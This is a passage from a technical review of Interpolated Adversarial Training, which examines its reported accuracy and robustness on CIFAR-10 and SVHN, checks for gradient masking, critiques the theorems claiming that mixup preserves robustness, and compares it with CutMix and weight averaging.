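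The training attack is still useful. With $\alpha=1$, a fifth of all draws of the mixing coefficient are below 0.1 or above 0.9, and in those blends a perturbation of at least $0.8\epsilon$ remains at every pixel that PGD perturbed by the full $\epsilon$ in both images. The journal version of IAT also proves that mixing acts like an additional perturbation on top of PGD's if the network is locally linear. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much robustness is lost by training on the weaker examples.

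### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Lamb and colleagues trained a wide residual network and the smaller PreActResNet18, each on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of close-up photographs of house numbers with the ten digits as classes. They trained for 200 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. The training attack was PGD-7 with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, and the test attacks had the same budget.

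The table gives error rates in percent, so lower is better.

| Data and network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide | Adversarial | 12.32 | 41.87 | 50.97 | 54.87 |
| | IAT, mixup | 6.45 | 33.83 | 49.88 | 54.89 |
| | IAT, manifold mixup | 6.48 | 35.18 | 50.08 | 55.18 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 | Adversarial | 14.12 | 48.56 | 57.76 | 61.00 |
| | IAT, mixup | 10.12 | 40.71 | 55.43 | 61.62 |
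| | IAT, manifold mixup | 10.30 | 42.48 | 55.78 | 61.80 |
| SVHN, wide | Adversarial | 6.14 | 29.10 | 46.97 | 53.47 |
| | IAT, mixup | 3.47 | 22.08 | 45.74 | 58.40 |
| | IAT, manifold mixup | 3.38 | 22.30 | 42.61 | 52.79 |
| SVHN, PreActResNet18 | Adversarial | 5.27 | 26.78 | 47.00 | 54.40 |
| | IAT, mixup | 3.63 | 23.57 | 47.69 | 54.62 |
| | IAT, manifold mixup | 3.61 | 24.95 | 46.62 | 54.13 |

Clean error fell in every case. On CIFAR-10 the wide network gained 5.9 points of clean accuracy and PreActResNet18 gained 4.0, while PGD-20 error rose by less than one point. The figures of 54.87% and 54.89% are nearly tied, but the reported spread for the IAT network is ±1.37 points, so a true difference of a point in either direction would fit these results.

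The wide network on SVHN is an exception. Its PGD-20 error was 58.40% with mixup, compared with 53.47% for adversarial training, and both figures have a spread of only about half a point. Lamb and colleagues wrote in the table's caption that their method improves robustness on SVHN. On this network, manifold mixup did improve robustness, but mixup reduced it under PGD-20. Under PGD-7, the mixup network had appeared slightly more robust than the baseline.

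This reversal is the extreme case of a pattern across the whole table, in which IAT's advantage shrinks as the attack gets stronger. On CIFAR-10 with the wide network, IAT with mixup is 8.0 points better than the baseline under FGSM, 1.1 points better under PGD-7, and level with it under PGD-20. Part of this is expected, because a network with a lower clean error starts with an advantage, and a weak attack leaves much of that advantage in place. But the trend gives no reason to think it stops at PGD-20, so IAT might well be less robust than the baseline under a stronger attack.

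TRADES splits robust error into natural error, the share of clean images that the network misclassifies, and boundary error, the share that it classifies correctly until they are attacked. In the wide CIFAR-10 network, IAT has a natural error of 6.45%, compared with 12.32% for adversarial training, but its boundary error under PGD-20 is 48.44%, compared with 42.55%. The rise in boundary error is about as large as the drop in natural error, so IAT recovered accuracy almost entirely on images that it does not classify robustly. That is still a real improvement for someone who faces no attacker most of the time.

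Lamb and colleagues report that adversarial training raises clean error by 178% over an ordinary network, while IAT raises it by only 45.5%. This comparison favours IAT, because the IAT network uses mixup and the ordinary network doesn't. An ordinary network with mixup has a clean error of 3.25%, and IAT's 6.45% is almost twice that. On PreActResNet18 the matching figures are 4.42% and 10.12%, so adding adversarial training to mixup more than doubles the clean error.

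Lamb and colleagues also compared IAT with an earlier network that other researchers had found by automated architecture search. That network had a clean error of 6.80% and a PGD-7 error of 49.9%, almost the same as IAT on the wide network. The search had trained 9,360 candidate networks for ten epochs each, whereas IAT trains one network with a fixed architecture. Mixing therefore wasn't necessary to reach this level of clean accuracy, but it took much less computation than the search.

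### What the baseline isolates

Lamb and colleagues also trained their baseline on clean images, so the 4.0-point and 5.9-point gains come from mixup, not from the clean half of the batch. A table of loss weights in the journal version is consistent with this. Equal weights without mixup give a clean error of 14.12%, the same as the PreActResNet18 baseline.

The clean half on its own may have contributed very little. Mądry and colleagues trained a similar wide network on adversarial images only and got a clean error of 12.7% and a PGD-20 error of 54.2%, compared with 12.32% and 54.87% for the half-half baseline. The networks differ in depth, so a difference of half a point means little, but a large benefit from clean images would probably have shown up.

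Mixup's usual benefit doesn't explain the gain either. In ordinary training, it reduced the wide network's clean error by only 1.2 points, from 4.43% to 3.25%. Lamb and colleagues suggest that adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training, so the extra examples from mixing are more useful there. They also cite an experiment on how much information the features retain. The weaker perturbations could also explain the gain. If mixing the adversarial images makes the training attack milder, clean error should fall for the same reason it does when training with a smaller budget.

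The 2019 experiments always applied mixup to both halves of the batch. Applying it to only one half would help separate these explanations. If most of the gain remained when only the clean images were mixed, neither the weaker perturbations nor the soft labels on adversarial images could be the main cause.

Training length is a further complication. Bunk and colleagues point out that adversarially trained networks can fit their training attack almost perfectly and still have less than 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 test images, which is a sign of overfitting. Late in training, robust test accuracy can even fall while robust training accuracy still rises, a problem known as robust overfitting. If Lamb and colleagues took their 2019 results from epoch 200, the baseline may already have lost some robustness, and mixup may have helped partly by slowing this overfitting. In that case, a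 baseline stopped earlier would be more robust than the one in the table.

### Checks for gradient masking

Lamb and colleagues ran several checks for gradient masking on PreActResNet18 with CIFAR-10. One was a transfer attack, which computes adversarial examples on one network and tries them on another. Without gradient masking, such examples should fool a network no more often than PGD on its own gradients. At a budget of 10/255, the mixup version of IAT had an error of 78.49% under PGD on its own gradients, compared with 48.74% on examples from the adversarially trained network and 51.35% on examples from the manifold mixup version. PGD on the network's own gradients was also the most effective attack at the two smaller budgets, 2/255 and 5/255.

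This rules out severe masking but would not detect a moderate amount. At 10/255, the check would fail only if PGD's error dropped below about 51%, so it could miss masking that hides more than 25 points of error. Transfer attacks are weak against most networks. An attack that queries the target network many times, such as Square Attack, is a more demanding test because it adapts to the target without using gradients.

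Another check was to run PGD for more steps, at a budget of 5/255. IAT's error rose from 41.29% at 5 steps to 45.03% at 20 and 45.56% at 1,000, while the error of the baseline, adversarial training without mixup, rose from 42.35% to 43.68% and 43.83%. IAT had the lower error at 5 steps but the higher error from 10 steps on. Both errors barely rose after 20 steps, so by then PGD on this loss had found almost all the adversarial examples it could reach from its starting points. The check would have been more useful on SVHN with the wide network, where going from 7 to 20 steps raised IAT's error by 12.7 points and the baseline's by 6.5, but the 2019 tables for that setting stop at 20 steps.

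Lamb and colleagues also varied the attack budget. The next table gives the error in percent for these runs and for those at 8/255, all with 20 steps on PreActResNet18.

| Attack budget (out of 255) | Adversarial training | IAT, mixup | IAT, manifold mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 14.12 | 10.12 | 10.30 |
| 1 | 21.44 | 17.90 | 18.24 |
| 2 | 28.54 | 25.57 | 25.71 |
| 5 | 43.68 | 45.03 | 43.23 |
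| 8 | 61.00 | 61.62 | 61.80 |
| 10 | 74.66 | 78.49 | 77.05 |
| 15 | 92.43 | 93.73 | 93.31 |
| 50 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The last row is the check for gradient masking. PGD succeeds on every image once the budget is large enough, so the gradients do lead to adversarial examples. Like the transfer attacks, this check rules out only severe masking. PGD could underestimate a network's error by several points at 8/255 and still reach 100% at 50/255.

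In the other rows, IAT is better than adversarial training at small attack budgets and worse at large ones. With mixup, the order changes somewhere between 2/255 and 5/255. Adversarial training with a smaller training budget would produce the same pattern, which fits the arithmetic on weaker perturbations. A direct test would be to train the baseline at budgets below 8/255, such as 6/255, choose the one that matches IAT's clean error, and compare the two models under the same attacks. The 2019 tables contain no such run, so they don't establish that IAT is better than training against a milder attack.

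### Margin losses and AutoAttack

All of the 2019 checks used FGSM or PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, whereas the classifier makes a mistake only when some other class overtakes it, so the perturbation with the higher loss may not be the one that causes a mistake. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the first class is correct. One perturbation changes them to 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31, and another to 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10. The first is better by PGD's objective because its cross-entropy is higher (0.97 compared with 0.82), but only the second changes the predicted class.

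A margin loss avoids this problem by measuring the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. A targeted attack avoids it by pushing the prediction towards one chosen wrong class at a time. Both may matter more for IAT than for ordinary adversarial training, because mixup trains the network to spread its probability over several classes. More steps, more transfer attacks or a bigger budget would not have revealed the problem, because none of them changes the loss.

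The journal version, published in 2022, added attacks of this kind, including targeted and untargeted forms of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a margin loss. The Carlini–Wagner attack produced errors of only about 29% to 34%, far below those PGD had already produced, so it was either too weak or too differently configured to show whether IAT resists margin losses.

AutoAttack revealed a larger loss of robustness than PGD-20 had. On CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the baseline's error under AutoAttack was 62.56% and IAT's was 66.35%, a difference of 3.8 points. Under PGD-20, no version of IAT had been more than 0.8 points worse than the baseline on CIFAR-10. In Lamb and colleagues' measurements, IAT therefore lost about four points of robust accuracy and gained four to six points of clean accuracy, which may be a good trade-off for many uses.

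## Arguments that interpolation should preserve robustness

The AutoAttack result fits poorly with a theorem in the same journal article. Lamb and colleagues conclude from the theorem that adding mixup to adversarial training should preserve robustness and may even increase it. Their proof extends the one for ordinary mixup in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020). Both proofs treat mixing an image with a second, random image as if it were a mild attack on the first.

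### Mixup as a gradient penalty

Zhang, Deng and colleagues prove their robustness result for two classes, 0 and 1, and a network with a single score $f(x)$. A positive score means class 1, and $p = 1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$ is the predicted probability of class 1. The cross-entropy loss is

$$\ell = \log\big(1+e^{f(x)}\big) - y f(x)$$

The label $y$ only multiplies the score, so training on a mixed label has the same average loss as picking one of the two hard labels at random. For a blend with the label 0.25 cat and 0.75 truck, that means the label "cat" a quarter of the time and "truck" the rest of the time. Mixup is therefore equivalent to keeping the hard label $y_i$ and moving the image $x_i$ part of the way towards a random training image $r$:

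$$x_i + (1-\lambda)(r - x_i)$$

This rewriting changes the distribution of $\lambda$, because an image that makes up most of a blend supplies the label more often. Under $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$, every weight is equally likely and $x_i$ supplies the label with probability $\lambda$. The adjusted density is therefore proportional to $\lambda$. Scaled so that it integrates to one, it is $2\lambda$, which is the density of $\mathrm{Beta}(2,1)$. The average share of the other image is then

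$$\mathbb E[1-\lambda] = \int_0^1 (1-\lambda)\,2\lambda\,d\lambda = \tfrac13$$

Everything up to here is exact. Zhang, Deng and colleagues then expand the loss in powers of $1-\lambda$ and stop at the second order. With $\bar r$ for the average training image, this gives

$$L_{\text{mix}} \approx L_{\text{std}} + \frac{\mathbb E[1-\lambda]}{n}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top(\bar r - x_i) + \frac{\mathbb E[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\mathbb E_r\big[(\nabla f(x_i)^\top (r-x_i))^2\big]$$

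plus a term for the curvature of $f$. The last sum is a gradient penalty, and it is large when the score changes quickly on the way from one training image to another. The original mixup paper by Zhang and colleagues already claimed that mixup penalises the gradient "along the most plausible directions". An attacker can choose any direction, plausible or not.

### From the penalty to an adversarial loss

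Zhang, Deng and colleagues connect this penalty to an attack by assuming that $f(x_i)=\nabla f(x_i)^\top x_i$, so the network is linear around each training image and has no offset. The curvature term then disappears. Their proof also requires the average training image to be zero, a condition that is missing from the theorem statement.

Under these assumptions, the average partner in a blend is an image of zeros, and blending in a share $1-\lambda$ of it multiplies the score by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 2/3$, a score of 3 becomes 2. For a correctly classified image, a score closer to zero means a higher loss.

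An attack can produce the same drop. The proofs measure attacks in the $\ell_2$ norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length. For a linear score, the best perturbation of length $\eta$ runs along the gradient and moves the score by $\eta\|\nabla f\|$ towards zero. This matches the effect of blending when

$$\eta = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{|f(x_i)|}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|} = (1-\lambda)\,\|x_i\|\,R_i, \qquad R_i = |\cos(\nabla f(x_i), x_i)|$$

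Zhang, Deng and colleagues prove the corresponding inequality to second order. If the network classifies every training image correctly, the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as the approximate adversarial loss for perturbations of length $\mathbb E[1-\lambda]\,\|x_i\|\,R_i$. A low mixup loss then implies a low adversarial loss within that radius.

They claim robustness only against small attacks, which they say tend to be single-step, and leave open whether mixup combined with adversarial training would resist PGD.

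### The theorem for IAT

Lamb and colleagues apply the same argument to the adversarial half of IAT. Let $\hat x_i = x_i + \hat\delta_i$ be the training image after the worst perturbation in the budget. Their Theorem 1 bounds the loss on blends of such images:

$$\mathcal L_a \ge \frac1n\sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le \epsilon_i^{\text{mix}}} \ell\big(f(\hat x_i+\delta), y_i\big) + E_1 + E_2, \qquad \epsilon_i^{\text{mix}} = R_i\, c_x\, \mathbb E[1-\lambda]\,\sqrt d$$

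The terms are:

- $R_i$ is the absolute cosine of the angle between the gradient $\nabla f(\hat x_i)$ and the attacked image $\hat x_i$. It is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular.
- $c_x\sqrt d$ is a lower bound on the length of every attacked image. With $d$ pixel values per image, $c_x$ is the typical size of a value in the faintest image.
- $\mathbb E[1-\lambda]$ is the average share of the other image. The theorem doesn't name the distribution, but the proof uses the adjusted one, so the value for IAT with mixup is 1/3 and not 1/2.
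- $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the errors of the approximations.

On this account, mixing adds a second perturbation of length up to $\epsilon_i^{\text{mix}}$ on top of PGD's. The earlier calculation, in which blending two attacked images weakened their perturbations, is compatible with this because the additional loss in the theorem comes mainly from fading the image towards the average image, which doesn't require a stronger perturbation.

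Lamb and colleagues infer that mixup does not weaken the effect of adversarial training. This doesn't follow, even if every premise holds and the errors are zero. Suppose network A has an adversarial loss of 0.8 and an $\mathcal L_a$ of 1.5, while network B has 1.0 and 1.2. Both satisfy the inequality. Adversarial training minimises the adversarial loss directly, so it would produce A, while minimising $\mathcal L_a$ would produce B, which is less robust. A very low upper bound on the adversarial loss is useful, but minimising the bound can still give a worse network than minimising the loss itself.

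### Mixup alone under PGD

If mixup provided much robustness, a network trained with mixup and no adversarial examples should show some of it. Lamb and colleagues trained three such networks in addition to the wide CIFAR-10 network already described. The table compares the test error of all four, in percent, with that of ordinary networks at a budget of 8/255.

| Data and network | FGSM, ordinary | FGSM, mixup | PGD-20, ordinary | PGD-20, mixup |
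|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide | 56.92 | 32.63 | 100.0 | 99.27 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 | 78.11 | 38.32 | 100.0 | 99.88 |
| SVHN, wide | 39.36 | 26.93 | 98.59 | 98.78 |
| SVHN, PreActResNet18 | 50.73 | 31.91 | 98.61 | 99.95 |

Mixup lowers the error under FGSM by 12 to 40 points and has almost no effect under PGD-20. On SVHN, the mixup networks do slightly worse than the ordinary ones. Manifold mixup does a little better, but its PGD-20 errors, between 94.00% and 98.34%, are still too high to count as robust.

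*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) reports a similar failure. In tests on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ PGD, mixup had the highest risk under attack of the augmentation methods compared. The risk rose with the share of training images augmented by mixup, but fell with the share augmented by classical methods.

These results don't formally contradict the theorem of Zhang, Deng and colleagues, which concerns the loss on training images within a radius that it doesn't fix in advance, but they rule out a useful radius at the usual budget. The distinction between single-step and multi-step attacks doesn't help either, because a bound on the worst-case loss covers every perturbation within the radius, however many steps the attacker took to find it, and FGSM and PGD-20 had the same budget in these tests.

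### Which premises fail

**The radius can be tiny.** Suppose images have two pixels, the training set contains only $(1,0)$, with label 1, and $(-1,0)$, with label 0, and the score is $f(x)=x_1+wx_2$. Every blend has a zero in the second pixel, so the mixup loss is the same for every $w$, and mixup training would not reduce $w$. With $w=0$, an attacker has to move the image $(1,0)$ a distance of 1 to reach the decision boundary. With $w=100$, a distance of 0.01 is enough.

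This example satisfies all the premises. The average image is zero, the network is linear with no offset, and it classifies both images correctly. The theorem still holds because the cosine drops from 1 to 0.01, which reduces the radius from 0.33 to 0.0033.

In both cases, the radius is a third of the distance to the boundary. If the score is linear with no offset, the distance from an image to the boundary is $|f|/\|\nabla f\| = \|x\|R$, and the theorem's radius is at most $\mathbb E[1-\lambda]$ times that. So a perturbation within the radius can never change the predicted class of a training image, whether or not the network was trained with mixup. The theorem holds even for a network whose boundary is very close to the training images.

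By a rough calculation, $R$ would have to be at least 0.38 on CIFAR-10 for the theorem to cover the usual budget of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, while the theorem's radius is about $4.6R$ if pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and typically differ from their average by 0.25. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.018, and a cosine that small gives a radius about a twentieth of the required size. The gradient of a trained network is not a random direction, so this isn't an estimate of $R$, but it shows how strong the alignment would have to be.

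Zhang, Deng and colleagues measured $R_i$ on 100 synthetic points in ten dimensions. In a small network, the lowest value rose from 0.00002 to 0.061 during training, and several points ended above 0.8. This is weak evidence about images, because even random directions in ten dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.3. They also argue that $R$ tends to grow once training accuracy reaches 100%, because the loss can then only fall if $|f|$ increases, and $|f| = \|\nabla f\|\,\|x\|\,R$. But $|f|$ can increase without changing $R$, since doubling all scores doubles both $|f|$ and $\|\nabla f\|$.

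**The network is not linear over the perturbation budget.** For a linear score, FGSM finds the worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation in one step, and PGD can't improve on it. The wide mixup network's error on CIFAR-10 is three times as high under PGD-20 as under FGSM, so the score must be far from linear within 8/255. The theorem requires linearity only at each training image and accounts for any nonlinearity farther away in its error terms, so its conclusion depends on how large those terms are.

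**The theorem gives no numerical limit on the error terms $E_1$ and $E_2$.** Both can be negative, so the inequality alone guarantees nothing about a particular network. The expansion is accurate when $1-\lambda$ is small. Lamb and colleagues argue that it usually is, citing $\mathrm{Beta}(0.5,0.5)$, for which about 40% of the adjusted weights are above 0.9. Their mixup experiments used $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$, for which only 19% are. On the same assumption about pixel values, moving a third of the way to another image covers a distance of about 6.5, nearly four times the longest perturbation in the budget. An approximation that already fails within the budget is unlikely to hold over that distance.

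Zhang, Deng and colleagues checked their approximation and found that the approximate and exact losses stayed close throughout training. However, they used a logistic regression and a two-layer network on a two-dimensional toy dataset, where the problem of unseen directions hardly arises.

*MixupE* (Zou, Verma and colleagues, 2022) expands the mixup loss to every order and concludes that keeping the remainder small requires many orders, possibly infinitely many. This qualification is notable because Kenji Kawaguchi, who co-authored the paper, also worked on both of the earlier theorems.

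**Offsets can reverse the penalty.** Lamb and colleagues point out that networks with ReLU activations and max-pooling satisfy the linearity assumption, but this is true only without bias terms. Batch normalisation also introduces an offset, since it subtracts a mean. For example, an image with a single pixel $x=2$ and label 1 has a score of 3 under $f(x)=5-x$. Blending in a third of a zero image reduces $x$ to 1.33 and raises the score to 3.67, which lowers the loss. A steeper slope would lower it further.

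Zou and colleagues found that some coefficients in the first-order term can be negative, in which case mixup encourages larger gradients. They observed negative values early in training on CIFAR-10 with both PreActResNet18 and PreActResNet50. This limits the theory but doesn't refute it, because the theorems only cover networks that already classify the training images correctly. Zou and colleagues plotted only the lowest coefficient over all images and classes, so their plots don't show how common negative values are.

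**The data may not be centred.** The theorem requires each pixel position to average to zero over all attacked training images. Lamb and colleagues instead standardised each image separately, which makes the pixels within an image average to zero. If the top of an image is usually brighter than the bottom, this won't remove that pattern.

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, avoid this assumption by expanding the loss around different points. They first move each image and its label towards the training-set averages, then treat the rest of the mixing as random noise with a mean of zero. When the mixing weight is drawn from $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$, images and labels move a quarter of the way. With ten equally common classes, the label of the true class becomes 0.775 and the others 0.025 each, as in label smoothing. Because the noise averages to zero, its first-order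 effect on the loss disappears. In this version, the first-order penalty that Zhang, Deng and colleagues match to an attack is just the effect of moving images and labels towards their averages.

**The network may not fit the attacked images.** Theorem 1 requires the network to classify every training image correctly under the worst perturbation in the budget. Lamb and colleagues argue that training error often reaches zero in practice. That is reasonable for clean images, but IAT trains on blends with weakened perturbations, and their tables report attack results only for test images. The theorem also assumes two classes, while CIFAR-10 and SVHN each have ten.

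### What the generalisation bound covers

Lamb and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss for new clean images. With high probability, this loss exceeds the IAT training loss by at most a complexity term plus a sampling term, minus two corrections. The complexity term measures how well the networks under consideration could fit random signs, and the sampling term shrinks with the square root of the number of training images. One correction is half the average increase in loss that the attack causes, and the other is the additional loss that mixup causes.

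The corrections mostly cancel, so they give IAT little advantage. If mixup adds 0.2 to the training loss, the bound on the gap falls by 0.2, but the gap is added to a training loss that is 0.2 higher, so the resulting limit on clean loss is the same on average. Any advantage would have to come from the complexity term, for instance if IAT leads to smaller weights.

Lamb and colleagues found some evidence that IAT leads to smaller weights. They trained a six-layer fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Adversarial training increased the overall size of the weights in every layer, and IAT avoided or reduced the increase. This fits their account, although a small network without convolutions is very different from the residual networks in the accuracy tables.

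The bound covers only the loss on clean images, so it does not guarantee any robustness. It also does not guarantee that IAT will have a lower clean error than adversarial training. The bound may not give a useful number, because its sampling term scales with the largest possible difference in loss, and cross-entropy has no upper limit.

The generalisation result of Zhang, Deng and colleagues for linear models is more informative about the conflict between the two goals. Their bound depends on the number of independent directions in which the training data vary, which can be far smaller than the number of pixels. The two-pixel example has only one such direction. Mixup's penalty controls the weights along those directions, which is enough to generalise to new images that vary in the same way, but it doesn't control the weights along the remaining directions, which an attacker can use.

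### Random labels and compressed features

Another argument for IAT is about how much detail the network's features retain. Some theoretical work links good generalisation to compression, where the features discard details of the input. Lamb and colleagues tested this by freezing trained networks and training a probe, a small two-layer network, on their features to predict random binary labels for 10,000 examples. Random labels have no pattern, so the probe can only succeed if the features retain enough detail to tell individual examples apart. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

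| Training of the frozen network | Probe's accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.08% |
| Adversarial | 97.00% |
| Manifold mixup | 64.17% |
| IAT, manifold mixup | 71.00% |

Adversarial training made the features less compressed, and manifold mixup made them much more compressed, with or without adversarial training. This is consistent with measurements on MNIST by Lamb and colleagues, who computed how many directions the features of each digit effectively use. The average over the ten digits was 3.3 for ordinary training, 5.4 for adversarial training with PGD and 2.4 for manifold mixup. They did not report a figure for IAT.

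Lamb and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may lower clean accuracy because its features lack compression. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the drop to overfitting on adversarial features. The probe results alone can't establish the compression account. IAT's features are more compressed than those of ordinary training, yet its clean error is higher on both datasets and both architectures. If compression determined clean accuracy, IAT would have the lower clean error.

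The experiment also changed the whole training method each time, so compression may be a side effect of whatever improved accuracy. Manifold mixup acts directly on hidden features. IAT with ordinary mixup recovered just as much clean accuracy, but there is no probe result for it. The probe's settings were the same for every network, so features on a smaller scale could be harder to fit in 200 epochs even if they contain no less information. A causal test would have to vary compression while holding the attack, the labels and the mixing fixed, and then measure clean error.

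## Mixing images before or during the attack

IAT attacks real images and then mixes them. Other schemes mix the images first and attack the result, or run the attack through the mixing step. Most of these other schemes were designed to improve robustness rather than clean accuracy, and several lower clean accuracy.

### Three orders of mixing and attack

Take a cat picture $x_i$, a truck picture $x_j$ and a mixing weight $\lambda=0.7$ for the cat.

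| Order | What PGD perturbs | Perturbation available in the blend | Label the attack opposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, then mix | Each picture separately | $\epsilon$ where the two changes agree in sign, $0.4\epsilon$ where they don't | "Cat" for one, "truck" for the other |
| Mix, then attack | The blend | $\epsilon$ everywhere | 0.7 cat, 0.3 truck |
| Attack through the mixing step | Both pictures, to raise the loss on the blend | $\epsilon$ everywhere | 0.7 cat, 0.3 truck |

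The attacker's problem in the second order is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(\theta,\ \lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j+\delta,\ \lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j\big)$$

In the third order, the attacker replaces $\delta$ with $\lambda\delta_i+(1-\lambda)\delta_j$ and chooses both perturbations within the budget. For a fixed $\lambda$, the attacker can reach the same blends as with $\delta$, because setting $\delta_i=\delta_j=\delta$ moves the blend by $\delta$, and a weighted average of two allowed perturbations never exceeds $\epsilon$. The third order therefore gives the attacker new options only if $\lambda$ can change too.

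The mixed label also changes what counts as a successful attack. Suppose the network gives the blend 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "truck", matching the label, for a loss of 0.61. A perturbation that moves half the probability to "dog" raises the loss to 1.30, but one that raises "cat" to 99% and leaves 0.5% for "truck" raises it to 1.60. PGD can therefore reach a higher loss by making the network overconfident in the main class than by causing a mistake. Training on such examples trains the network to keep the proportions right, which may not help much against a test attack on an unmixed picture.

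### Mixup against early stopping

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tested mixup as a remedy for robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, their wide network's robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Early stopping, which keeps the best checkpoint, avoids this drop.

They compared remedies on a PreActResNet18 trained against ten-step PGD. Their version of mixup mixes the images first and then attacks them, according to Bunk and colleagues. They also tried Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each image. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD, with the best setting they found for each method. For early stopping, the final network is the checkpoint they chose using 1,000 held-out images.

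| Remedy | Final network | Best checkpoint on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| Cutout, 14-pixel square | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup, $\alpha=1.4$ | 50.9% | 53.7% |

Mixup's best checkpoint is 0.4 points ahead, but the checkpoints in that column were selected using the test images, and mixup's final figure has a spread of 1.3 points. Rice and colleagues concluded that neither augmentation improves on early stopping. The network still overfitted with weak mixing and underfitted with strong mixing.

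### Why weight averaging changes the result

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, got more out of the same augmentations by averaging the network's weights over training. After each update, they moved a second copy of the weights, $\theta'$, slightly towards the current ones:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

They used $\tau=0.999$ and tested the network with $\theta'$. With this $\tau$, the average mostly reflects the last thousand or so updates, or about ten epochs at their batch size of 512.

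Averaging the weights helps if recent versions of the network are equally good but make different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots from one run, all with a robust accuracy of about 53%. Of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot misclassified an average of 888 that the other two classified correctly. Averaging the snapshots' predictions in an ensemble can correct some of those errors, and averaging their weights approximates the ensemble while running only one network. The two are equivalent only if the output is linear in the weights over the range that the snapshots cover, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

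Robust overfitting limits the benefit of averaging model snapshots because the later snapshots are worse. With ordinary augmentation (padding and random cropping), robust accuracy was highest at $\tau=0.9925$, an average over roughly the last 130 updates, and a longer average did worse. With CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, robust accuracy stayed flat late in training, and longer averages kept helping up to the longest tested.

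Mixup also keeps robust accuracy from falling late in training. Its best checkpoint was clearly less robust than the best one with ordinary augmentation when neither used averaging, but more robust with averaging, which reconciles this result with that of Rice and colleagues.

Rebuffi and colleagues trained wide, 28-layer networks with mixup and the TRADES loss. The robust accuracies below are for averaged weights, under AutoAttack combined with a second targeted attack.

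| Mixup setting | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| No mixup | 54.44% |
| $\alpha=0.1$ | 55.61% |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 55.27% |
| $\alpha=1.4$ | 53.75% |

The last row uses the $\alpha$ that Rice and colleagues found best without averaging, but here it does worse than no mixup. The best setting was $\alpha=0.2$, which mixes images only lightly. About two thirds of its blends give one image more than 90% of the weight. Rebuffi and colleagues report that mixup raised robust accuracy by 0.91 points. They show its clean accuracy only as a point on a plot, so the exact figure isn't available.

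A gain of about a point is small but probably real. In an earlier version of the same work, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained ten networks with ordinary augmentation and found a spread of 0.39 points.

The gains from CutMix were about three times as large on wide networks. All figures are again for averaged weights, and the numbers after "Wide" are a network's depth and width.

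| Network | Clean, ordinary | Clean, CutMix | Robust, ordinary | Robust, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12% | 80.57% | 50.52% | 52.28% |
| ResNet-34 | 84.68% | 83.35% | 52.52% | 54.80% |
| Wide 28-10 | 84.32% | 86.09% | 54.44% | 57.50% |
| Wide 34-10 | 84.89% | 86.18% | 55.13% | 58.09% |
| Wide 34-20 | 85.80% | 87.80% | 55.69% | 59.25% |
| Wide 70-16 | 86.02% | 87.25% | 57.17% | 60.07% |

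On the four wide networks, CutMix raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.0 points on clean images and by 2.9 to 3.6 points under attack. The two ordinary ResNets gained robustness but lost clean accuracy, so improving both seems to require a large network. Both also improved on CIFAR-100, where the 28-layer wide network went from 59.05% to 62.97% on clean images and from 28.75% to 30.50% under attack. On SVHN, robust accuracy rose by only half a point. Rebuffi and colleagues expected this because many SVHN images contain several digits, which makes patches misleading.

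CutMix may also partly substitute for more data. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 outside images, CutMix lowered the robust accuracy of the 28-layer wide network from 63.05% to 62.06%, though it still helped the largest network.

Pasting may work better than blending because it produces more diverse images. Rebuffi and colleagues generated 10,000 images with each method and found the nearest neighbour of each by a measure of visual similarity. For mixup, 95.9% of the neighbours were training images and 0.3% were test images, compared with 84.0% and 4.5% for CutMix, so mixup images stay closer to the training set. Diversity can't be the full explanation, though, because a larger $\alpha$ moves the blends further from the training images and made robustness worse. In the later version of the work, the researchers add that blending destroys fine detail, which a patch preserves locally,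 and that robust training needs this detail. On this account, distance from the training images matters less than how the method changes them. The plots for Cutout and CutMix fit this, as both methods worked best with large patches, about 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image.

### Guided interpolation

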